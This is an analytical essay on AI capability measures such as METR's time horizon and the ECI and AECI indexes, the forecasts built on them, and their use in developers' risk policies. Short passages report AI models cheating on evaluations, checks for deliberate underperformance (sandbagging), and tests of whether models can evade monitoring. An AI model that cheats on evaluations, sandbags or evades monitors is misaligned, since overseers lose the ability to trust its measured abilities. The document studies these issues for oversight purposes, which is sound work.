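The measure is too unstable to support much confidence in that rate. It depends on where the falling curve for people crosses the falling curve for the model. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small change to either can move the crossing point a long way. The measure's author acknowledged the problem in a discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The author considered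 the forecast more robust, because the date when AI matches people moved only from early to late 2026. Still, a measure that can change this much with how much the human testers are paid is of little use for comparing models.

For very long tasks, it isn't clear whose time METR should measure. Cotra pointed out that one person has to do a typical one-hour task alone, whereas several people can divide a month-long project. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. This would shorten long tasks more than short ones and so lengthen the doubling time. If a team could finish in 40 hours a project that takes one person 167 hours, going from one-hour tasks to that project would take 5.3 doublings instead of 7.4, and the same progress by AI would have a doubling time almost 40% longer.

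## Forecasts made with these measures and how they fared

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that in 2024 no one could usefully predict benchmark scores for 2027, because nobody had yet built tests hard enough for that year's models. The time horizon and the ECI have no ceiling, so a forecaster can give the probability that either will reach a certain value by a certain date, and others can check the forecast later. People have used both measures to extend trend lines, set questions for panels and model when AI will take over AI research.

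Extending a trend line requires choosing a curve. METR fitted three curves to data on models released from 2019 to early 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. METR also rejected the logistic curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would have greatly changed the curve's ceiling.

### METR's month-long tasks

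In March 2025 METR extrapolated its trend and forecast that by the end of the decade AI would have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person a month (167 hours). The longest horizon at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. Reaching 167 hours requires 7.4 doublings, which at METR's rate of 212 days each would take until the middle of 2029.

The forecast is still open, but progress has been much faster than METR expected. The same calculation gives a horizon of about three hours for February 2026. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and the lower bound of its interval was 5.3 hours. The calculation gives six to seven hours for September 2026, but the best models could reportedly finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours, by then. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November, a 40-hour horizon in September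 would grow to about 85 hours by the end of the year and pass 167 hours in the spring of 2027, two years earlier than forecast.

METR had seen signs of faster growth among the 2024 models but based its forecast on the six-year trend. The choice was defensible because there were so few recent models, but the forecast was wrong by a wide margin.

### AI 2027

Two weeks after METR's announcement, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), which described month by month how AI might automate AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later. One of their supporting models extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to the level at which AI could replace the best programmers. Unlike METR, they expected each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before.

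In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the first year of the AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as predicted. The clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified, where the prediction for mid-2025 was 85% and the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

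The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which curve is treated as the prediction. The group's original graph contained an error, and measured against it, the 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the predicted pace. Measured against a central trajectory from the forecasting model itself, it grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace. Readers had only the graph to use for comparison. In August 2025 a reader of *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread on LessWrong, compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with a line that reached four hours by the end of that year, and saw strong evidence against accelerating growth. The corrected comparison is more favorable to the forecasters, who also did the grading, but they published both figures.

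The scenario's next test will probably go worse. Its central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Even if the 50% horizon reaches 85 hours in December, the 80% horizon, usually about a fifth as long, would be about 17 hours, a seventh of the prediction. A curve with ever shorter doubling times can match the data for a year and then rise far above them. Naam found a larger gap for real work, with the scenario's 80% horizon more than 110 times as long as OpenAI's and Google's internal figures.

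### The AI Futures Project's later models

In December 2025 the group released a new model, which at first also relied on METR's data. Its main output is the date of the "automated coder" milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

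Part of the change came from METR's revision of its test. The new version, TH1.1, showed a faster trend than TH1, and METR added results for three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take about 11 more doublings, which is roughly 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one. Counting from February 2026, even the new rate gives a date in late 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumption that doublings get shorter, which METR's data up to then could neither confirm nor rule out.

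By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to depend on the time horizon alone. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. The forecasters gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and some weight to revenue. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict but much harder to measure. Kokotajlo put it at 2, and the evidence he considered ranged from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

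Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three. The group acknowledged that its existing views might have subconsciously biased it, though its members had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the parameters.

The most aggressive version of the August forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. That month Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from a METR report on Anthropic that the factor was already 1.7. They all now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, whereas in August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. The 1.7 figure that overturned the forecast was an estimate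 with a wide margin of error rather than a count that anyone could check.

### A survey that asked about FrontierMath

With a panel, researchers can compare many forecasters on the same questions. In late 2024 Sage, the group behind the website AI Digest, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. It asked five questions about benchmarks, including FrontierMath, four about OpenAI's risk categories, one about revenue and one about public concern.

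The FrontierMath question was soon out of date. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts for 2026 appear below, answered the survey on 13 December 2024, when the best score was about 2%. A week later, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3. If that figure was right, people who answered after the announcement had a large advantage over those who answered before it. Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, so a question about the "best score" has to specify whose measurement counts.

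The AI Futures Project reports that the survey's respondents predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual best was 81%. It also reports that they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Cotra was also too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and too low on revenue, predicting $17 billion in annualised revenue when the survey's organisers counted $30.5 billion. The survey is weak evidence of who forecasts well in general, because it had only 11 questions about a single year, and one fast or slow year would shift most of the benchmark results together.

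In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited forecasts for that year too, covering benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion through the end of December.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at four hours and 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours in case the recent faster rate continued.

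Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later, on 5 March. She wrote that her predictions about software engineering already felt "much too conservative", because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. She no longer thought it very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if METR could measure it. If the September figure of a working week is about right, her 24-hour median was already too low by then. At METR's latest rate, the figure would be about 85 hours at the end of the year, which is between her two forecasts and closer to the second.

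Cotra noted in the correction that she by then worked at METR. In her January post, she did not mention her employer and referred to the people building METR's new tasks as "they", so it is unclear whether she had already joined. The AI Prophecy Index, a site that tracks public forecasts about AI, lists her as a METR researcher who previously worked at Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI's largest funder.

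Cotra also predicted the top ECI score at the end of 2026. The record at the time was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median of 169 was close to a straight extrapolation. The top score had reached 173 by mid-November. Epoch AI had raised some older scores by about two points during the year, too little to explain the miss.

She used the ECI forecast to derive one for FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3. A model with an ECI of 169 should score about 85%, but she expected the actual figure to be nearer 80%. Because of errors the audit later found, a model that gave only correct answers could have scored no more than about 57% on the version that existed in January, so her forecast could hardly have come true without the correction. On version 2 it seems likely to be met, since GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder Tier 4.

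Such errors are easy to see when the numbers are published, but Cotra's other forecasts for the year were harder to score, as she found in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had named five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by December and five that it probably would not. By August, AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which settled one of the five she had thought likely. But she could not decide whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, because nobody seemed to have documented a case. She had also doubted that AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By then it had solved more than a dozen open problems, but readers objected that it might not explain its solutions well enough for a journal. With help from two AI models, she judged that milestones overall were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

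### Forecasts by staff and by outsiders

METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* considers what might follow if AI sped up AI research. It starts from METR's own trend, which suggested that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. In February 2026, a METR researcher published a model of when AI will do nearly all AI research. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which used METR's data, so the two models are not independent and their agreement would add little evidence. In March, METR researchers spent two hours simulating work with AI that had a 200-hour time horizon, as a way of thinking through a forecast rather than making one.

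Epoch AI's statistical projections have done better than its informal judgements. The top ECI score in November was within the range predicted by Epoch's September trend line, but the FrontierMath problems that Epoch thought might resist AI for decades lasted no more than 14 months.

The table below compares forecasts by people inside and outside the measuring groups. The September horizons are approximate, and the 80% figure is a fifth of the 50% figure.

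| Forecaster | Quantity and date | Prediction | Latest result | Error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 50% horizon, September 2026, on its trend | 6 to 7 hours | About 40 hours | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | About 120 hours | About 8 hours in September | Probably too high |
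| Sage survey, late 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours in September | Too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Top ECI, end of 2026 | 169 | 173 in November | Too low |

The table does not show that either group forecasts better. Cotra's forecasts are hard to assign to either group, since she may not yet have joined METR in January and the ECI is Epoch AI's measure. The year being forecast may have mattered more than the forecaster's employer, because both forecasts for 2025 were too high, while three of the four for 2026 look too low. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he acknowledged that progress had been slower, with GPT-5 reaching only two hours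 and 17 minutes. In 2026, progress was faster than expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then did so again.

Anyone with METR's published data could have made a better forecast than Cotra's January median by extending the recent trend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an early 2026 forum post, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. Starting from Opus 4.5, that rate gives a time horizon of about 65 hours at the end of the year. The post also charted a return to seven-month doublings by December, but METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown. So there is no good evidence that working for the organization that does the measuring improves a forecast. Testing this would require putting the same questions to staff and outsiders on the same day for several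 years.

Some staff have an advantage unrelated to skill, because they know results that outsiders are still forecasting. METR says there can be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it. Nothing suggests that any employee has exploited this, but it would make a comparison of accuracy unfair, and it would matter a great deal if money were at stake.

### When the series changes before the question closes

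Cotra's question about the 2026 time horizon shows that forecasters cannot rely much on the measure staying fixed. Two weeks after her forecast, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. On 3 March it corrected its curve fitting, and on 20 November it published results from TH2. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks and wrote that this would "somewhat change the task distribution", but she did not adjust her forecast for this.

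Even a small revision to a measurement can change how a forecasting question resolves. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours and 30 minutes, then cut it to about 12 hours in a March correction. A forecasting question on whether any model would pass 14 hours by the end of February would have resolved "yes" on the day it closed, but "no" if it had been resolved a week later.

Continuing an old series is often impossible. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates, partly because companies had withdrawn some models and others would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. The AI Futures Project therefore had to adjust for the new task set before grading predictions its forecasters had made with the old one. The grade of 1.04 includes that adjustment, so it reflects the forecasters' judgement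 as well as METR's data.

A series can also stop without any announcement. METR does not promise to measure every notable model, and in August 2026 its results page still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR had last added to the page on 8 May, and the tasks were by then too easy for the best models. The answer to a question about the longest reported horizon on 31 August would have depended more on METR's capacity and the limits of its tasks than on the progress of AI.

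*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* reports the same limit for a related measure, the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks to get even a rough figure. A forecast scored against that figure would depend partly on invented results.

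Better wording would prevent some of these problems. Question writers can specify the edition of the data, the date on which to read the value, and what happens if the measurer stops. They can also ask about growth instead of level, such as how many times longer the best horizon will be than GPT-5's on the same tasks. Errors that affect both models equally then cancel out, including the factor of 2.3 by which ErnestScribbler estimated that all the horizons could be off. Asking about growth doesn't help when a revision affects old and new models differently, as TH1.1 did.

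### Whether a forecast gives the measurer a stake

Whoever runs the test can influence whether a forecast comes true, even without altering a result. METR estimates the human times for most of its longest tasks. It also decides which models to test first, which runs count as cheating and when a figure is ready to publish. If a colleague has publicly predicted 100 hours, each of these decisions could make the prediction look better or worse.

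Cotra's case is somewhat reassuring. She announced her error within two months, although she could have waited until December and blamed the tasks. She is also not among the 11 contributors Kinniment and colleagues list for the November update, and in March she described the capability evaluations team as colleagues rather than as her own team. METR's results have also shown growth about twice as fast as its own 2025 forecast.

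That last result is only partly reassuring, because an organisation that warns about the dangers of fast progress could find it easier to accept that its forecast was too low than that it was too high. METR has not yet had to report growth well below its forecast, so nobody knows how readily it would revise its tasks, or leave them alone, in that case.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have similar freedom in choosing how to calculate the grade. In February the AI Futures Project reported that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, but other ways of averaging the results gave figures from 58% to 84%. In August it reported 70% to 90%, after dropping some older predictions. The dropped predictions included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, with their clear miss on SWE-bench Verified, and compute predictions that had mostly been on pace. The group disclosed each choice, so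 readers can recalculate the grade. METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so outsiders can also check its arithmetic, but they cannot repeat its judgements about private tasks.

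## AI developers' use of the measures in launches, training and risk policies

AI developers use scores from Epoch AI's and METR's tests to advertise new models, to choose what to train them on, and to judge whether they have become dangerous. A high score helps sell a model but can also oblige its developer to add safeguards or slow down, so the same developer can want a high score at a launch and a low one in a risk report.

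### Launches and system cards

OpenAI kept using FrontierMath in its announcements after the dispute over o3, and it reported 98% on Tier 4 when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI probably ran at least part of that test, because the score covers all the private problems and Epoch AI had withheld 20 of the original 50 from OpenAI, though OpenAI may have received the rest since then. Companies with no access to the problems depend on Epoch AI for a score, as xAI did with Grok 4.

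METR nearly always has to measure time horizons itself, because about 85% of the TH1.1 tasks are private. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to read the model's written reasoning, caught many cases of cheating, and judged it unlikely that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR's confidence that the results were not misleading rested partly on OpenAI's own answers to an "assurance checklist".

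METR did another evaluation of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its progress report for June 2026. METR also tests models whose developers may not have asked for an evaluation. Its progress report for November 2025 lists two Claude models, OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

Developers sometimes describe the measure incorrectly. A text apparently by Anthropic, which the Chinese site 53AI republished with a translation, says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR's figure refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, on which the model would succeed about half the time. The text does repeat METR's warning that the result was near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

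Developers also use the measures in system cards, the technical documents they publish with a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, METR and Epoch AI tested an early version, and Anthropic used their findings in assessing whether the model could automate AI research.

After the launch, Epoch AI also checked Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was much better both at finding weaknesses in software and at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Epoch AI already had much of the data and the ECI method, which it modified to combine about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks. It concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits. Most of the benchmarks measure only that skill, so they are much weaker evidence about finding weaknesses.

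### When a measure becomes a training target

The crudest way to inflate a score is to train a model on the test's questions and answers. A developer can also train it on reworded copies, or buy new practice tasks of the same kind. Buying practice tasks breaks no rule, and it is the hardest of these methods to detect because the training data contains nothing copied from the test.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, describes how a developer could use METR's published task descriptions to generate similar tasks, or hire data vendors such as Scale, Mercor and Surge to write them. Most of the tasks that then mattered for the leading models involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering, and OpenAI had openly said it was targeting these skills in its Codex models.

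Developers have commercial reasons to train models for the work METR's chart measures, so the chart mostly tracks the skills they are working hardest to improve. Other skills may be improving more slowly. The post's author did not accuse any company of training to improve its position on the chart. Training choices can also lower a score. The author suspected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task that took people two to four hours because Anthropic was cautious about teaching hacking.

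Practice on tasks like METR's could make a model's general progress look much larger than it is. In the earlier example of a curve with a steepness of 0.6, if practice raised a model's ability by one logistic unit on such tasks alone, its time horizon would grow by 1.7 doublings, or just over threefold. At the 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026, a forecaster would count this as six months of progress. If developers gave every new model the same amount of practice, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be about right. If they buy more practice tasks every year, the doubling time will be too short to measure general progress accurately.

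Withheld and newly written questions can reveal whether a model has memorised a test. The FrontierMath holdout comparisons found no sign of wholesale memorisation. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school word problems to match those in GSM8K. Some smaller models did several percentage points worse on the new problems, which suggests they had learned part of the old test. The leading models did about equally well on both. There is stronger evidence of memorisation for SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found models reproducing the original human fixes exactly.

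METR's TH2 is also a new version of an old test, with tasks that METR had not used before. Developers could not have trained on these tasks, and the doubling time was still consistent with the TH1.1 estimate, so leaked TH1.1 tasks are unlikely to have produced the trend.

None of these checks detects practice on the same kind of task. A model that has practised thousands of programming problems will do well on new programming problems too. Testers have to change the type of work to find out whether the gain is general, and models do worse when they do. Maintainers rejected many software fixes that had passed the automatic tests, no model reliably met the required standards on Epoch AI's own office tasks, and METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These results are a reason not to treat progress on automatically scored software tasks as progress in general. They don't show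 that the benchmark gains are false, since a company that wants programs written benefits from a model that has practised programming.

The ECI gives some protection against developers training for a particular benchmark, because that changes only one of dozens of scores. The protection is much weaker when developers buy practice tasks across all of programming and mathematics, which would raise many scores together.

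### Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had responded on Epoch AI's behalf in the dispute over FrontierMath, announced Mechanize, a company that makes practice tasks for AI models. He founded it with other former Epoch AI staff, including Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The company's stated aim was to make it possible to automate all human work.

Mechanize builds reinforcement learning environments, such as a simulated office computer where a model can practise tasks. Like these environments, a test such as HCAST or SWE-bench Verified consists of a task, a set of tools and a scoring program. The main difference is that developers are supposed to keep the test out of training. People who can write hard tasks that a program can grade can therefore sell that skill to developers as well as use it to test their models.

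Critics saw the company as a betrayal of Epoch AI's purpose. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it almost confirmed that Epoch AI's research had directly helped people build more capable models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, said he respected the founders' work at Epoch AI but was sad to see the new company, because he thought automating most labour would be a great loss for most people. Besiroglu argued that automation would bring enormous growth and higher living standards.

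The evidence does not fully support Habryka's inference. Epoch AI publishes most of its research, so developers could use it whether or not anyone left to start a company, and the founding of Mechanize does not show that anyone passed on private test material. But the founding does expose a weakness in Epoch AI's safeguards, because rules about funding and data access don't cover what employees know when they leave, such as how to build a test and which skills the best models still lack. Nat Friedman, the investor who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot, also backed Mechanize.

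### METR's horizon in risk reviews

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds of dangerous capability and describes what the company plans to do when its models reach them. One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including a survey of staff about their use of Claude, and found the evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own evaluations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields.

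METR also used its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 in its March 2026 review of another Anthropic risk report. The central estimate was 12 hours, and the upper end of the interval was 66 hours. A company can emphasise the central figure at a launch, but the upper end matters more in a safety argument, which has to show that a model cannot do something.

By August, Anthropic's own tests of research tasks had also become too easy, which made a measure without a ceiling more important. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations were saturated and that the company had become less sure of its low estimate of the risk.

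### The AECI

Anthropic built that measure, the AECI, from the code Epoch AI had published for its index. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic.

In the AECI, few models have scores on both the internal and public benchmarks. If those models are unusual, perhaps because Claude models are especially good at programming, every internal benchmark could appear too easy or too hard relative to the public ones. Anthropic therefore does not treat AECI scores as comparable with Epoch AI's.

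The two scales have given similar results for models that appear on both. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.5 on the AECI and 142.7 in Epoch AI's September data. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 an AECI of about 161. Epoch AI gives 162.5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as another configuration of the same model. The o1 scores agree partly because Anthropic took most of its data on other companies' models from Epoch AI. The Mythos 5 comparison is a somewhat better check, but outsiders cannot make one for a model that Anthropic does not release.

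To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one line to its best models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations in the Mythos Preview system card, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen. Anthropic estimates that the index rose 13.6 points a year for its models up to Opus 4.6. If that was the earlier rate, the new rate would be 25 to 58 points a year. Anthropic fitted the earlier line to only eight models.

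Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed its threshold. *Overview*, from the same summary of the system card, reports that the company held this conclusion with less confidence than ever before and attributed the faster rise to advances by human researchers. The index can show that models are improving faster, but it can't be used to check that explanation, because the curve would look the same whether people or AI systems had found the better methods.

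The next releases seemed closer to the earlier trend. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7 about one point above the line from before Mythos Preview, or less than a month of progress, and Mythos 5 on the long-run trend. Later estimates rose again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a ratio of about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, and about 1.9 after METR's November report added unreleased models.

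### The threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

The policy's current definition of a doubling is stricter than a slope ratio of 2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a year must bring as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

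Anthropic can also meet the threshold by expecting such a doubling, without having observed one. It announced in a filing of 10 November 2026 for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold this way, based on its forecasts for future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, states that this model had not met the threshold, although Anthropic was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's expected progress rather than that one model.

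There is good reason to allow forecasts here, because a company that waits for a clear bend in the AECI may act too late. A capability index rises only after someone has trained and tested a better model, by which time the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Relying on forecasts creates a different problem, because Anthropic now measures the trend, predicts where it will go, and decides whether the prediction meets its own threshold. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In this case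 Anthropic decided against its short-term interest, which makes the decision easier to trust. The arrangement would be much less reassuring if a future forecast let the company avoid its obligations.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic about the summer's evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the danger from the models of 15 July was low but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

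The AECI can also miss the ability that the threshold is about. Anthropic's August report describes "Model 2", which the company used only internally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, points out that the model was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had left out general skills the model did not need for research. An index that averages over hundreds of tests will understate the ability of a model that specializes in AI research, the kind of model the policy is meant to detect.

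### The proposal to pace development with an index

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use pretraining loss to slow down together. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers would agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they were better able to understand and monitor their models.

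Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it ignores the later stage of reinforcement learning. He supported the argument with AECI scores for OpenAI's models, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports alongside their losses:

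| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan's argument depends only on the models being ranked in the right order, so it holds even if, as Lewis objects, the gaps on such a scale have no fixed meaning.

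Kaplan proposed combining a capability score such as the ECI, measured after all training, with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and with an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would verify the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar plan, in which evaluators from several organisations would have roughly the same access as a company's internal risk teams.

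A limit based on the ECI would give developers a reason to seek low scores, whereas at a launch they want high ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how to cheat on loss. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite because it treats every text containing a Z as impossible. They want auditors to examine the training methods and data, and to try to bring out abilities that a company has hidden.

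A developer could lower an ECI score more simply, by testing the model with poor tools or by leaving out skills that many benchmarks reward. Model 2's score may have been lowered this way unintentionally. The limit would also have to specify an edition of the index, because Epoch AI's revisions during 2026 raised some older models' scores by about two points, enough to push an unchanged model over a limit.

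### What a common scale lets outsiders check

The best argument for developers adopting these measures is that outsiders can then use the same scale to question the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate loss on their own code, so nobody can compare the levels of their curves. The AECI is an imperfect way to compare models from different developers, but Anthropic can place OpenAI's models on it, and anyone can compare the results with Epoch AI's public figures.

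One outsider has used the public index to challenge the interpretation of Anthropic's acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a continuing discussion thread, nostalgebraist wrote after METR's November report that Anthropic's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and that this could be seen in the ordinary ECI, without internal data. Improvement in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If Anthropic's acceleration came from the same change in training methods a year later, it could be explained without AI systems doing research.

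The public data cannot show whether that is right, because two companies can have the same change in slope for different reasons. But people without access to Anthropic can use the data to propose a specific alternative that others can test. Growth should stay at the new rate if the doubling came from a one-off change in training, but keep getting faster if AI is increasingly automating research. In the second case, Anthropic will see the acceleration in its unreleased models before Epoch AI can measure it in public ones.

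## METR's assessment of AI progress inside Anthropic

Outsiders normally learn what an AI model can do only when its developer releases the model. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data, including data on unreleased models, and METR's staff did this from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. METR published its assessment on 5 November, together with a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report.

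### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. METR's own list of the data, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work.

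Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, although METR got more data than it had expected. METR mostly interpreted numbers that Anthropic had produced, including scores on the AECI, the company's version of Epoch AI's index, whereas for its time horizon METR chooses the tasks, runs the models and checks the runs for cheating.

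Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment but supplied free tokens, which METR used mainly for data analysis. METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

### Twice the earlier rate

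Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is the AECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If every AECI point represents the same amount of progress, a year at the new rate would bring nearly as much progress as two years did before. Lewis disputes that assumption for the ECI.

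That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied the analysis, for instance by assuming a different spread of task difficulties, and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken 13 months if the ratio is 1.1 and almost three years if it is 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so the wider range is the better guide to what the AECI alone can establish.

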